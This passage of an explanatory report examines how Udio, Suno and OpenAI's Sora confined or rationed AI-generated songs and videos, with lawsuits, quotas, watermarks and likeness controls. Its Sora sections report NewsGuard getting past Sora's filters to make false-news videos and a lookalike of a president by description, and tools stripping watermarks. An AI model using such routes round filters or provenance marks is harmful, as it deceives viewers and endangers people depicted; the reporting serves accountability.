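On 10 September 2026, Universal signed a similar agreement with ElevenLabs, a company best known for AI voices. Fans will be able to use a new platform to remix and combine songs by artists who opt in. The platform has no name or release date yet, and ElevenLabs will keep it separate from its existing music app and its programming interface for developers.

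Neither Universal Music Group (2026) nor ElevenLabs (2026) says whether fans will be able to take their remixes off the platform. Confinement would fit Universal's general position, since one of its executives has indicated that Suno's refusal to build a walled garden was a key reason the two companies had not settled. The separation from ElevenLabs' other products may also suggest confinement, because it would allow stricter rules for the licensed songs alone. But it is too early to count this agreement as a second case of output confinement.

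### The harm that confinement targets

The labels mainly want to stop generated songs from competing with their artists on streaming services. These services typically divide a pool of royalties according to plays, so every play of a generated song leaves a little less for everyone else. Fraudsters can exploit this by uploading generated songs in bulk and using bots to play them. When Music Business Worldwide asked Sanchez about this kind of fraud in May 2026, he said that users of the new platform won't be able to take a song off it and use it for something else.

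Keeping songs on the platform is well suited to preventing streaming fraud, because a song has to reach a streaming service to earn money there. The damage comes from large numbers of songs, so a few leaks would do little harm. Starstruck will also refuse to make generic songs, which are the obvious choice for fraud.

Fingerprinting could achieve some of this without a ban on downloads. If every distributor checked uploads against Udio's fingerprints, people could keep their files and streaming services could still reject the songs. But a single distributor that didn't check would leave a gap, and the checks wouldn't cover a song used in a home video or advertisement. Sanchez says artists want control over distribution above all, and fingerprints on streaming services would give them only part of it. He also describes the present rules as a way to win artists' trust, and thinks some songs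 might be allowed off the platform in two to five years if everyone involved is comfortable with that.

The original complaint against Udio was that it trained its models on recordings without permission. In April 2026 Udio said in court that it had obtained training audio from YouTube, some of it with a downloading tool called YT-DLP, but it denied infringing Sony's recordings and argued fair use. Keeping new songs on the platform doesn't undo that copying or compensate the musicians whose work Udio used. The licences compensate some of them, but an independent artist without a participating label, publisher or distributor may get nothing.

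Confinement also does not stop the model from imitating existing songs. Zachary Bishop, an electronic musician from Iowa who performs as Zanther, sued Udio on 4 December 2026. According to Boles, Bishop typed "Song in the style of Zanther" in August 2025 and received a song in which, he alleges, about 30 seconds substantially reproduce one of his choruses. In June 2026 he tried three more prompts, each naming one of his songs, and he says one result had a lead melody very similar to his original. No court has tested these claims yet. But the later prompts came more than seven months after Udio closed its platform and promised filtering, so if Bishop is right, the filters did not protect him.

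Bishop also argues that cheap generated songs dilute the market for his music. Keeping songs on Udio weakens that argument for those made since downloads stopped, because few of them can reach his listeners, but not for songs that people downloaded earlier.

In the Sony case, Udio has to hand over a sample of prompts and outputs from its generation log by 18 December 2026. A confined platform makes this kind of outside inspection possible, but Udio's closed design does not provide for it, and it is happening only because of the lawsuit. The sample may show how often prompts that name an artist produce close copies, which would help outsiders judge whether Udio's filters work.

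### What happened to the users

Many customers were angry, but there is no public count of how many left. An Associated Press story in the San Mateo Daily Journal described an "apparent exodus" after the shutdown, and heise wrote that many people in a Discord chat had lost interest in using Udio. People angry enough to post are a poor sample of all subscribers, and some who threaten to cancel never do. Sanchez said in May that he can see how many users leave and how many subscribe, but the published interview gives neither number.

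The best available usage figures come from Hu, and they compare Udio with Suno in the spring of 2026:

| | Udio | Suno |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly plays of the top songs, on the platform itself | about 100 | more than 200,000 |
| Could songs leave the platform? | No | Yes |

Hu concludes that the walled garden "tanked" engagement with Udio. The gap between Udio and Suno is huge, and losing the ability to post songs elsewhere is a plausible reason for it. But the figures don't show how much of the gap existed before Udio stopped downloads, and Suno may already have been far ahead. Udio's early rate of 864,000 songs a day doesn't show the earlier gap either, because it counts songs made rather than songs played.

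Udio also fell behind in quality. Its models date from March 2025, and rgb.ir reports that in August 2026 the newest of them ranked fourteenth of fifteen for songs with vocals on the comparison site Artificial Analysis. Hu herself notes that Udio is neglecting its website in favour of Starstruck. Some people would probably have left for better songs even if Udio had still allowed downloads.

The figures suggest that very few people hear Udio songs on Udio. V_in in the exposure formula is therefore tiny, and nearly all the remaining exposure comes from leaked songs and songs that people make elsewhere. Having such a small audience helps with containment, though it hurts Udio's business. But if Udio's former users now make the same songs on a service that allows downloads, the total number of AI songs competing with musicians may hardly have changed.

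Hu thinks a licensed app could still find customers. She cites a MIDiA Research survey of four English-speaking countries, in which only 6% of consumers used AI music generators every month. But 68% of those users paid for a music subscription, compared with 36% of all consumers. She is unsure whether fans will keep paying to make remixes they can't post, since much of the pleasure comes from sending them to friends and watching people react.

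A much larger closed platform might partly solve that problem. In May 2026 Spotify, which has over 290 million paying subscribers, and Universal announced a paid add-on for making AI covers and remixes. Hu argues that fans on a platform that size could share songs with each other without the songs ever leaving it. But by the exposure formula, a harmful song there could also reach a big audience without leaking.

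### How songs got out anyway

The largest known way songs left Udio was through downloads that the company itself allowed. Users had been free to download since April 2024, and the window in November 2025 gave them a last chance to save the rest. Udio has not said how many songs they downloaded. If users had kept up their early pace for only two months, they would have made more than 50 million songs before the shutdown, so even a small fraction would be a large collection. Earlier in 2025, Civitai's users had similarly saved models ahead of a ban.

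People can still record any song made since Udio removed the download button, using a microphone or software that captures the sound on its way to the speakers. DRM makes it harder to save the stream directly, but Udio didn't adopt it until more than eight months after removing the button. Ripping tools can work well even when a service tries to prevent people from saving its streams, as Udio showed when it used one to collect training audio from YouTube.

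Neither Udio nor the labels appear to have published figures on how many songs leak. The number may well be low on the current service, where few songs interest anyone but their makers. It could be higher on Starstruck, because a convincing Charli XCX version of a Taylor Swift song, Hu's hypothetical example, would interest many people besides its maker. Such a song would be much closer to the mass-market goods that Biddle and colleagues had in mind.

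Udio therefore plans to keep looking for Starstruck songs after they leave its platform. The fingerprints help only if distributors check them, and Hu calls getting the whole industry to do so a "massive coordination challenge". The watermark is a backup, but a weak one if it is as easy to remove as the audio watermark that Nemecek and colleagues tested. When Music Business Worldwide asked why control would work now when copy protection on CDs had failed, Sanchez called Udio's control a "best effort" and did not claim that it would be airtight.

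A useful test would be to count Udio songs among new uploads to streaming services before and after the shutdown. Services that use Audible Magic's fingerprints should be able to attempt this, but they would have to separate songs made before the shutdown from newer ones, because people can still legally release songs they saved during the window.

### Taking back a right but not the files

Udio withdrew the right to download from every user at once, including people who had paid for it, without needing anyone's cooperation. But it had no technical way to revoke files already on people's computers. It also gave up the legal means to revoke those songs, because it applied its original terms to the download window and so confirmed users' right to keep and sell what they had saved.

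Udio could give customers two days to download their files because one more pop song does very little harm. A provider that closed its platform to contain working malware or abusive deepfakes could not do the same, however unfair the loss seemed to honest customers. It would have to withdraw everything without notice or inspect each item before releasing it. Udio's experience suggests that either would bring angry customers and possibly lawsuits, which is a reason to settle export rules before customers build up years of work on a platform.

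Starstruck's terms avoid the ownership dispute by never giving fans the recording, so Udio will be able to delete a song an artist objects to without taking away something the fan legally owns. Artists still have to ask each website to take down copies that have left the platform. Sanchez wants Congress to make this easier with a national right of publicity, which would let people object to uses of their voice or likeness under one law instead of different laws in each state.

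## Suno: a music generator that rations and marks its downloads

Suno, Udio's larger rival, still lets people download songs, but it limits how many and marks them so that other companies can recognise them. Paying subscribers could download unlimited songs until 3 September 2026, when Suno introduced monthly quotas. It had promised such limits in November 2025, when it settled its lawsuit with Warner.

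### The download quotas

Free users get seven downloads in total, Pro subscribers get 20 a month and Premier subscribers get 60 a month, according to Suno's *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026). Subscribers who run out can buy more. Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ* states that a song counts as one download no matter how many file formats and stems the user takes, and that unused downloads don't carry over to the next month. On every plan, people can still play their songs in the app and share links to them without limit.

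Subscribers now have to use one of their downloads on a song before they can release, sell or license it, according to Music Business Worldwide's *5 things to know about Suno's BMG licensing deal*. Free users may keep their seven files but can't use them commercially. Remixes of other users' songs can't be used commercially even after a paid download.

The quotas cover old songs as well as new ones. Suno announced them 24 days in advance, while Udio gave its users two days to save their libraries. Under the quotas, a Pro subscriber with 1,000 saved songs still to download would need more than four years to download them all. For people who had already paid for a year of unlimited downloads, the FAQ only explains how to cancel.

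Suno says the quotas will make it harder for "bad actors to mass-export music". Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month* takes "bad actors" to mean people who flood streaming services with generated songs, sometimes for fraud. In *How We're Building the Future of Music Responsibly*, Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman (2026), expects the vast majority of users to notice no difference. He says most songs on Suno are personal, such as a lullaby for a child, and may never be released publicly.

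The download quotas are small compared with the number of songs each plan lets people make. Generating songs uses credits, and 50 credits make ten songs, according to Suno's *What type of plan do I have?* The table combines that rate with each plan's price and credit allowance.

| Plan | Price per month | Songs a user can make | Songs a user can download | Price per download |
|---|---|---|---|---|
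| Free | $0 | about 300 a month | 7 in total | free |
| Pro | $8–10 | 500 a month | 20 a month | 40–50 cents |
| Premier | $24–30 | 2,000 a month | 60 a month | 40–50 cents |

A Premier subscriber who exported every song used to pay about 1.5 cents for each. Exporting 2,000 songs a month through ordinary downloads within the quotas would now take 34 Premier accounts, which together cost about $1,000.

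That may not be enough to stop fraud. If a streaming service pays a third of a cent per play (an assumed figure), 150 plays cover the cost of a 50-cent download, and bots can easily supply that many. The quotas do more against fraudsters who avoid attention by spreading their fake plays over thousands of songs, because they need so many downloads.

### How many songs can still leave

Each month, subscribers could export a total of 20 songs per Pro subscriber plus 60 per Premier subscriber. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* reports that Suno had more than $300 million in annual recurring revenue and more than 2 million paying subscribers as of February 2026, but does not break them down by plan. The revenue works out to about $12.50 a month per subscriber, which at the higher prices would fit one Premier subscriber for every seven on Pro. This rough estimate ignores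 discounts and sales of extra credits.

On that estimate, 1.75 million Pro subscribers could export 35 million songs a month and 250,000 Premier subscribers could export 15 million, a total of 50 million. RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026) reports that the French streaming service Deezer was receiving about 90,000 AI songs a day in July. That is about 2.7 million a month from all generators together. Suno's customers could therefore export about 18 times as many songs as Deezer receives without anyone exceeding a quota, so the quotas restrict individual accounts but put no practical limit on the total.

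The exemption for Suno Studio raises the ceiling much further. Studio is a browser-based production suite from which Premier subscribers can export stems and full multitrack recordings without limit. If all 250,000 of them used all their credits and exported every song, they would export 500 million songs a month. Adding the Pro subscribers brings the total to 535 million, almost eleven times the ceiling without Studio. Exports on that scale are unlikely, but the exemption means a fraudster could again get 2,000 songs a month from a single Premier account, at 1.5 cents each.

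Exporting through Studio probably takes more work than clicking a download button, although software might automate it. Suno could also look for accounts that export hundreds of songs this way and suspend them, since its guidelines prohibit using bots to evade its systems. The company says it exempted Studio from the cap to protect professional workflows. This leaves what Lampson would call a legitimate channel uncapped, but the need is real, because a producer may export many versions of one song while working on it. A separate, generous quota for Studio would have served most producers and still stopped the heaviest exporters.

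Quotas also do little about a song that is harmful on its own. Someone who makes one defamatory song, or one convincing imitation of a singer, needs only one download, and a free account provides seven. When downloads are scarce, people will use them on the songs they expect others to want. In the exposure formula, the quotas lower the leak rate l but probably raise V_out, the number of views or plays each leaked copy draws.

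### Marks that distributors could check

Suno's second control is to mark its songs. Shulman announced in August that the company would adopt audio watermarks and fingerprints that were "durable and resistant to tampering". *A New Partnership with Believe and TuneCore* (Shulman, 2026) described both as recently introduced. Neither announcement includes test results. The EU's marking duty would have required something similar by 2 December anyway.

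The marks could be most useful at the distributor. Independent musicians generally can't upload songs to Spotify directly, so they use a distributor such as DistroKid or TuneCore, which delivers the files to many streaming services. The distributor could check each new file for Suno's watermark or fingerprint before delivering it, then refuse the song, label it or watch its plays more closely.

Suno's new terms allow it to record in the file a song's origin, which plan it came from, and whether the user obtained it as a permitted download. A distributor that could read this information would be able to reject songs from free accounts. It might also catch songs that people recorded while playing them in the app, which the terms forbid. People could still make such recordings, but they would have trouble releasing them. To catch these recordings, Suno has to put the mark in the streamed version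 too, and the mark has to survive recording. So far Suno has only reserved the right to add these details, and audio watermarks did badly in Nemecek and colleagues' tests.

Distributors can use Suno's watermark to choose which songs to check for fraud, but it doesn't prove fraud, because harmless songs carry the same kind of mark. They have a financial reason to check. Since April 2024, Spotify has charged them €10 a month for each track on which it detects flagrant fake streaming. TuneCore passes the fee on to the account holder and removes the track from every service. One month's fee would buy at least 20 downloads, so the fee is a stronger deterrent than the quota for fraudsters who expect to be caught.

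Other ways of identifying AI songs have gaps that a watermark could fill. Spotify's credits for AI use rely on musicians to disclose it. Spotify also has an "AI Personas" label, which *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they're humans or AI* (Carman, 2026) described before its introduction. The label applies to artist profiles, so a Suno song released under a real person's name would not get it.

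Deezer runs its own detector on uploads rather than relying on generators to mark their songs, and by October it had kept more than 42 million AI tracks out of its recommendations, according to Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. Deezer says it filters 99.9% of AI music. If that is right, streaming services can already find most AI songs without Suno's help. A generator's own mark could still add information about the user's plan and might cause fewer false alarms. False alarms can harm musicians, since DistroKid's recent attempts to clean up its catalogue have sometimes removed legitimate human artists.

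Suno's download quotas and new watermarks don't apply to songs that people downloaded before it introduced these measures, although Suno could fingerprint any originals it still stores.

### Why some music companies accepted exports

Suno had strong commercial reasons to keep offering downloads. In June 2026 it raised more than $400 million at a valuation of $5.4 billion, according to Reuters' *AI music startup Suno raises funding at $5.4 billion valuation* (2026). Its valuation seven months earlier was $2.45 billion. More than 100 million people have used the service. Judging by Udio's angry subscribers and small audience, a complete ban on downloads would have put much of that business at risk.

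Warner let Suno keep downloads when the two settled in November 2025, although Warner had just licensed its music to Udio, whose users can't take songs off the platform. Music Business Worldwide's *Universal and Suno are in a PR battle over 'walled gardens'* repeats a suggestion from Ingham, the site's founder, that Warner may have feared losing the market to foreign companies beyond the labels' reach. Some Reddit users predicted the same thing, and one expected "a model from China to fill the gap". The substitution problem arises here too, and it is serious if people care more about keeping their songs than about which generator made them.

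Warner's original terms would have stopped free users from downloading songs at all. Suno has not explained why it changed this to seven trial downloads, but a few free downloads presumably help to sell subscriptions.

BMG, which had never sued Suno, licensed its recordings and songs to the company in August 2026. The agreement covers artists and songwriters who choose to take part and settles Suno's past use of BMG's music.

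Believe changed its position the most. In April 2026 it blocked songs made with Suno from distribution, including through TuneCore, which it owns. In September it became a Suno partner, and it will distribute songs made with Suno's new models. Shulman says the quotas, watermarks and fingerprints will apply to the music that Believe and TuneCore distribute. Believe also had a financial reason to agree, because it licensed music to Suno, whose partnership agreements include a share of revenue. Outsiders can't tell how much the controls influenced Believe's decision compared with the money.

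Suno released its new models, called v6, on 9 September and retired all its older ones. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026) reports that Suno trained v6 from scratch on licensed music and on data about which of two versions of a song its users had preferred. Suno says it used no data from Universal or Sony. *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026) covers a second lawsuit, in which both labels argue that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music.

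After Suno retires a model, people can still play the songs they made with it, download them within the quotas, and sell them if they pay for a plan. Believe's offer covers only songs from the new models, so Believe needs a way to tell those songs from older ones.

### Walled gardens or open studios

Universal has refused to license Suno, and the dispute became public in early 2026. Michael Nash, Universal's chief digital officer, argued for walled gardens in Billboard's *UMG's Chief Digital Officer Talks Udio Deal, Suno Lawsuit* (2026). He thinks fans should be able to play with an artist's music inside a service. But if they can take the results to Spotify or TikTok, he argues, the AI company is using artists' work and names to make songs that compete with those artists.

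Universal wants artists to choose whether to take part, and Nash also doubts that many would if the resulting songs could appear beside their own on Spotify. On this view, licensed remixes require a closed platform, because artists will let their voices be used only if they know where the results will go.

Nash's other concern is royalties. Universal removed its music from TikTok in 2024 partly because TikTok proposed to pay for AI-generated content on the same basis as artists' recordings. Nash says this would have diluted the money available to artists, and that Universal was prepared to "die on" that hill. The agreement that ended the dispute three months later included protection against such dilution.

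Paul Sinclair, Suno's chief music officer and a former Warner executive, replied in February with a memo titled "Open Studios, not walled gardens". He argued that if the industry had locked music into closed systems over the past 25 years, streaming as people know it would not exist, and neither would the platforms where billions of people legally use music in their own videos. He also credited openness with helping bedroom producers reach the charts and turning fans into creators.

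The strongest evidence for Sinclair's side comes from people who use Suno as one step in making music. The singer-songwriter Ali Gatie told Axios that he uses it to turn rough ideas into demos, which he then finishes with his producers. A demo that can't leave the app is of little use to him. Many personal songs that pose no threat to anyone, such as one a couple wants to play at their wedding, are also of little use if they can't leave the app.

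Sinclair's example of streaming only partly supports him. Spotify is open to musicians, who can send their recordings to every service at once, but it is a closed system for listeners, who pay for access and can't keep an ordinary file of the song. Many listeners evidently accept this. Suno's users both make the songs and are often their main audience, so the history of streaming doesn't settle whether the system should be open or closed for them.

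The two men are also partly talking about different kinds of songs. Nash's argument is most convincing for a remix that uses a real singer's voice and name. Suno blocks prompts that name an artist, and the songs it lets people export are supposed to be new. Nash's objection would apply much more directly to Suno's planned products built around individual artists. In *Introducing v6*, Shulman (2026) says artists will be able to opt in to these products and get paid, but does not say whether fans will be able to export the results.

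Nash's main objection to ordinary Suno songs is that they compete for plays and royalties. Musicians have always competed with new songs, so this objection would be weaker if Suno had trained only on music it had permission to use. But Suno has admitted that it obtained training audio from YouTube, so Universal can say its own recordings helped build the competitor.

### What happened when labels dropped copy protection

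The record companies have already tried restricting what people could do with songs they bought. In the early 2000s they sold most downloads with DRM copy protection. EMI began selling its catalogue without DRM in 2007, and the other major labels followed over the next two years.

Because the labels dropped copy protection at different times, Laurina Zhang, a management researcher, could measure its effect on sales. In *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail* (2018), she compared albums whose label had just removed the protection with albums from labels that still used it, so market-wide trends, such as the growth of online shopping, would show up in both groups. Removing copy protection increased digital sales by about 10% on average. Sales of less popular albums rose by about 30%, while sales of the most popular albums did not rise.

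A likely explanation is that sharing helps people discover music they would otherwise never hear, which matters less for albums that are already famous. This supports Sinclair's view that restrictions can do more harm than they prevent, particularly for obscure songs, which make up almost all of the music on Suno.

But Zhang measured sales of the albums that had carried the protection, and the labels that owned those albums gained when they sold better. In this dispute, Suno and its users would gain if generated songs circulated more widely, and Nash worries about the musicians who might lose plays to those songs. Zhang's study is therefore a good reason for Suno to allow downloads, but not for Universal to want them.

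Nash draws a different lesson from the same period, when he says file sharing halved the industry's revenues worldwide. He says that opposing new technology is futile and that labels should get involved early enough to shape it. Universal's licences for closed platforms follow from that view.

### How much AI music reaches listeners

AI songs now make up a large share of uploads but a very small share of listening. *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour* (Belfiore, 2026) reported that in July 2026 they passed half of all the tracks Deezer receives each day, without taking a comparable share of plays. In response, Deezer planned to delete tracks linked to fraud and tracks that nobody had played for months. Spotify removed more than 75 million spam tracks in the year to September 2025, though that figure is not limited to AI music.

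Many listeners have AI music in their playlists without knowing it. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 74% of people who use streaming services think they have no fully AI-generated songs in their playlists, but that 57% do, according to Deezer's own data. A single song is enough to be counted in the 57%, so people may still listen to very little AI music overall.

On a call with investors on 6 March 2026, Nash himself put "organic" consumption of AI music, meaning plays by real people, at less than 0.5% of the total. He added that Universal saw no sign of AI materially diluting its royalties. Four days later he told a conference in London that people had exaggerated the risk on the basis of a few anecdotes.

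Critics quickly used this against Universal, because its 2024 complaint had warned that songs made with Suno would overrun its catalogue and substantially dilute royalties. National Law Review's *Universal Music Group May Have Admitted "Dilution" Theory in Copyright Infringement Case* (2026), an article by the technology-industry group Chamber of Progress, argues that Nash may have conceded the claim has no factual basis. Suno's lawyers read his remarks aloud at a hearing on 12 March. Universal called them irrelevant and asked the judge to stop Suno from seeking the data behind them, but the judge refused.

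The remarks weaken Universal's claim of present harm and the case for confining songs to protect its royalties. If services paid for AI plays like any others, 0.5% of listening would take at most 50 cents from every $100 of royalties. But Chamber of Progress goes too far in treating that as settling the question. Nash was talking about Universal's revenue, and an independent musician who makes background music may face much more competition from AI than Universal's stars do.

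The figure also leaves out plays by bots. Deezer has said that up to 85% of plays of fully AI-generated songs on its service in 2025 were fraudulent. If that share and Nash's 0.5% both held across the industry, AI songs would account for roughly 3% of all plays, most of them fake. This only indicates the scale, because the two numbers come from different companies and methods, but it suggests that fraud could divert more money than real listeners do unless the services catch it before they pay. Suno's quotas address the right problem, though the Studio exemption makes them easy to get around.

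In October 2026, Universal and Sony asked a federal court in Manhattan to make DistroKid disclose how much AI music it handles, according to Houghton (2026), in *UMG, Sony Sue DistroKid To Reveal Scale Of Suno, AI Music*. They want monthly totals of the tracks DistroKid's detection software analysed and flagged, and the royalties the flagged songs earned. The labels need evidence of market harm to defeat Suno's fair use defence, and Suno does not track songs after users export them.

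DistroKid is a sensible place to look because it delivered nearly 12 million tracks to one major streaming service in six months, more than half of everything that service received. In one analysis, Suno had made 92.8% of 1,743 AI tracks, and DistroKid had distributed 77.6% of the releases with an identifiable distributor. That analysis appeared on LinkedIn and covers a tiny fraction of AI music, so neither percentage is a reliable estimate for the whole market.

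DistroKid says it will cooperate with the legal process. If its monthly totals extend beyond September 2026, they could also show whether fewer AI songs reached streaming services after Suno introduced its quotas. The main case may produce a ruling on fair use before then. PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that on 30 October Suno asked the court to pause the newer lawsuit, which covers more than 60,000 recordings, until it has decided the fair use question in the main case.

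## Sora: a video app whose clips spread to other platforms

Sora was OpenAI's app for making and watching short AI videos. It opened on 30 September 2025, and users could download their clips from the first day. OpenAI marked the clips to show where they came from and gave people some control, inside the app, over clips that showed them. OpenAI announced the app's closure on 24 March 2026 and shut it down on 26 April.

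### The app and its filters

The app ran on a new model, Sora 2, which generated video with speech and sound effects. Users typed a description and typically got a ten-second clip in under five minutes. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) describes a feed where people could watch and "remix" each other's clips. The feed favoured clips from people the user followed and clips likely to give the user ideas. OpenAI said it wanted people to create videos, not to spend as long as possible watching them.

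At first, Sora was available only by invitation in the United States and Canada. Even so, it was downloaded one million times in its first five days, according to *OpenAI's Sora* (Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2025). A month after launch, OpenAI temporarily dropped the invitation requirement in four countries and opened the app in Thailand, Taiwan and Vietnam (BGR, *Sora Gets Character Cameos, Invite-Free Access, And Expands To New Markets*, 2025). An Android version followed in early November.

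OpenAI checked every prompt before making a video and then checked the video's frames and soundtrack. To test these filters, it ran thousands of prompts meant to produce forbidden videos through a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, then counted how many of the resulting videos the filters caught. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the filters blocked 95.1% of videos with forbidden violence and 98.4% of sexual videos that used someone's likeness. They also wrongly blocked about 1% to 5% of harmless videos, depending on the category.

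OpenAI published no such results for scams or fake news. It acknowledged that filters can't easily recognise some deceptive videos, because the deception depends on context. A fake news bulletin that friends share as a joke in the app might deceive viewers on TikTok. OpenAI relied on marks and tracing to reduce this risk, so they mattered most for the clips that its filters struggled to stop.

### Control over a person's likeness

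To appear in Sora videos, people recorded a short video of themselves speaking, which OpenAI also used to verify their identity. OpenAI first called the resulting likeness a "cameo" and later a "character". Owners could keep their likeness for their own use or share it with people they approved, mutual followers or everyone. According to OpenAI's *Characters*, they could also set rules for how they appeared, such as never in violent or political videos.

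Owners could withdraw permission at any time. They could also see and delete any video that included their character, even other people's unpublished drafts. The app notified them when someone used their likeness, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025). This is an unusually strong form of revocation because the person shown could delete a video without persuading OpenAI or the video's maker that it was harmful.

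OpenAI tried to block videos of real people who had not made a character, including public figures. But users made videos of Michael Jackson, Martin Luther King Jr. and the children's television host Mister Rogers doing outlandish things. According to AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026), OpenAI cracked down only after protests from families' estates and an actors' union. All three men were dead and could not use the consent controls, so others had to complain for them.

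By March 2026 OpenAI had relaxed its rules to let users turn photos of family and friends into videos if they attested that everyone shown had agreed. In *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), OpenAI promises stricter filters for these videos and a watermark whenever someone shares one. But the change meant relying on the uploader's word instead of an identity check. OpenAI also gave people in photos no equivalent of the character owner's right to see and delete every draft.

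### Marks and the internal search

At launch, OpenAI described three ways to identify a Sora clip. Every video carried a visible watermark, a small logo that moved around the picture, and was also supposed to carry C2PA metadata. OpenAI also had search tools that, according to *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), could trace an image or sound from a suspect video back to Sora "with high accuracy". OpenAI did not publish the accuracy figures.

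Like the log matching that Krishna and colleagues tested on text, the search didn't depend on a mark in the file. But only OpenAI could run it, so a journalist or victim who found a suspicious clip had to ask the company for help.

By March 2026 many of the visible watermarks also included the creator's name, whereas most watermarks identify only the provider. As long as the watermark was intact, anyone who saw the clip on another site could tell which Sora user had made it. OpenAI's list of safeguards did not include an invisible watermark in the picture itself, the kind that Nemecek and colleagues found could survive ordinary edits. Once a clip had lost its logo and metadata, tracing it depended on the internal search.

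### How OpenAI let clips out

Clips left Sora mainly through the download button. Users could download their own clips without publishing them, according to *How to Download Sora Videos*, a guide from the video-editing company Kapwing. Someone could therefore make a deceptive clip for use elsewhere without any other Sora user having a chance to report it.

OpenAI made one important exception by not letting anyone download an unpublished draft that included another person's character. This confined outputs on a small scale and gave the person shown a chance to delete the draft while it was still only in the app. The protection ended once the maker published the clip, though published clips with another person's character always carried a visible watermark.

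OpenAI soon began offering some downloads without the visible watermark. Around 11 October 2025, less than two weeks after launch, users of the $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan noticed that the watermark had disappeared from videos they made from text, including older ones. Roboin Blog (2025) reported the change and found no official announcement. OpenAI later confirmed part of the change, saying that Pro users could download videos without a watermark if the only character in them was their own. At launch, OpenAI had promised a visible watermark on all outputs, but by March it said only that "many outputs" had one.

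Unmarked downloads are useful to filmmakers, who can't easily use footage with a cartoon logo moving across it. They also make deception easier, though the price and the billing records would probably deter some scammers. More importantly, once OpenAI sold unmarked downloads, viewers could no longer rely on the logo to identify Sora videos, and could infer even less from its absence.

Sora's programming interface was the most open way for clips to leave OpenAI's platform. Developers could order videos in bulk, extend each one repeatedly to as long as two minutes, and download it as an ordinary file. OpenAI's *Video generation with Sora* told them to copy files to their own storage if they wanted to keep them, because most download links expired within an hour. OpenAI promised at launch to put a moving watermark on videos downloaded from its website and app, but the developer guide mentions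 no visible mark.

This route also weakened tracing. If a company built its own video service on Sora, OpenAI's records would lead only to that company's account, and the company would have to identify the customer. OpenAI partly compensated with stricter limits on content. The interface would not generate real people, rejected photos with human faces and blocked human characters by default, though customers could apply for access to them. It was therefore little use for making a deepfake of a neighbour, but it could still be used to fake a news event with invented people.

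### One clip from draft to repost

A hypothetical example shows how much control remained at each stage. Anna lets her mutual followers use her character. Ben, one of those followers, makes a realistic video of her shoplifting, and the filters miss it. He publishes the video and downloads it. A stranger then posts a copy on TikTok, and Anna deletes the original from Sora.

| Step | Tracing | Revocation | Auditing |
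|---|---|---|---|
| Ben makes a draft | OpenAI can link it to his account | Anna can delete it before he can download it | OpenAI and Anna can inspect it |
| Ben publishes it | Other users can also see who made it | Anna or OpenAI can still delete the original | Other users can report it |
| Ben downloads it | The watermark may show his name | Nobody at Sora can delete his file | OpenAI can't see what he does with it |
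| A stranger reposts it | The watermark works if intact; otherwise OpenAI has to search | Anna has to ask TikTok to remove it | TikTok, not OpenAI, has the viewing records |
| Anna deletes the original | OpenAI can match the copy only if it kept something to compare | The original is gone, but the copy stays up | The deletion may destroy evidence |

Anna's best chance to stop the video is while it is still a draft, because she can see it and Ben can't yet download it. But he can publish it within minutes, before she looks at her phone. Axios reported that people could approve or delete videos of themselves. OpenAI's pages describe rights to review and delete such videos, but no waiting period before publication. If Ben needed Anna's approval to publish, her control wouldn't depend on how quickly she reacted.

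Revocation can also make tracing harder. If Anna's deletion erased everything OpenAI held about the video, the company might not be able to link the TikTok copy to Ben. A provider can avoid this by keeping a fingerprint of the video and the account number after it deletes the video, though this reduces users' privacy. OpenAI has not said whether its search tools could find deleted videos.

Sora also lacked full auditing, in which an independent outsider is entitled to read the logs. Anna could inspect videos of herself and OpenAI could inspect everything, but nobody outside the company could check how many harmful clips people had downloaded or how often the internal search found the right account.

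### Tests of the marks

Free services for removing Sora's logo appeared almost immediately. In October 2025, a reporter tried three of them for 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web*, and each removed the logo cleanly within seconds. The test was very small, and 404 Media did not report how many videos the reporter tried, but it shows that people needed no technical skill to remove the logo.

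In the same month, Rubinson and Chomnalez, analysts at NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, tried another free tool for removing the watermark. It took about four minutes and left a slight blur where the logo had been, but they thought the result could still fool an unsuspecting viewer. Neither they nor 404 Media measured how long OpenAI or another platform took to remove a harmful video.

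NewsGuard's main test was whether Sora would make videos of false news stories. On 14 October two analysts selected the 20 most recent false claims in the company's database, leaving out six about named public officials because Sora was supposed to refuse those. They asked for a video of each claim and, if Sora refused, tried up to two other wordings.

Sora produced videos for 16 of the 20 claims, 11 of them at the first attempt. The videos included a Moldovan election official destroying ballots and a Coca-Cola spokesperson announcing a boycott of the Super Bowl. Sora made videos for all five of the claims that came from Russian influence operations. Twenty claims are too few to give a precise failure rate, but they are enough to show that Sora did not reliably refuse hoaxes.

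The analysts also got a video resembling Ukraine's president by describing him without naming him. Five days later, the same request failed from several accounts. OpenAI may have fixed the filter by then. A provider can make such a fix centrally for every user, but it doesn't affect videos people have already downloaded.

*OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, a forum post, reports a separate test that used two standard C2PA tools to check videos downloaded from Sora's website for hidden metadata. Ordinary downloads had the visible logo but no metadata, while Pro downloads without the logo did have metadata. This contradicts OpenAI's statement that all Sora videos carried both. It is one person's test of one download route, and OpenAI may have changed the system later. If the result was typical, anyone who removed the logo from an ordinary download had a file with no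 mark left.

Even intact watermarks did not always help, since a logo only helps viewers who notice it and know what Sora is. NewsGuard found three Sora videos, all with the logo intact, that appeared to show police pepper-spraying left-wing protesters. The videos drew millions of views on X, Instagram and TikTok, and many users seemed to believe them. Sora had refused a similar request during the NewsGuard test, so its filters were also inconsistent.

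### How far the clips spread

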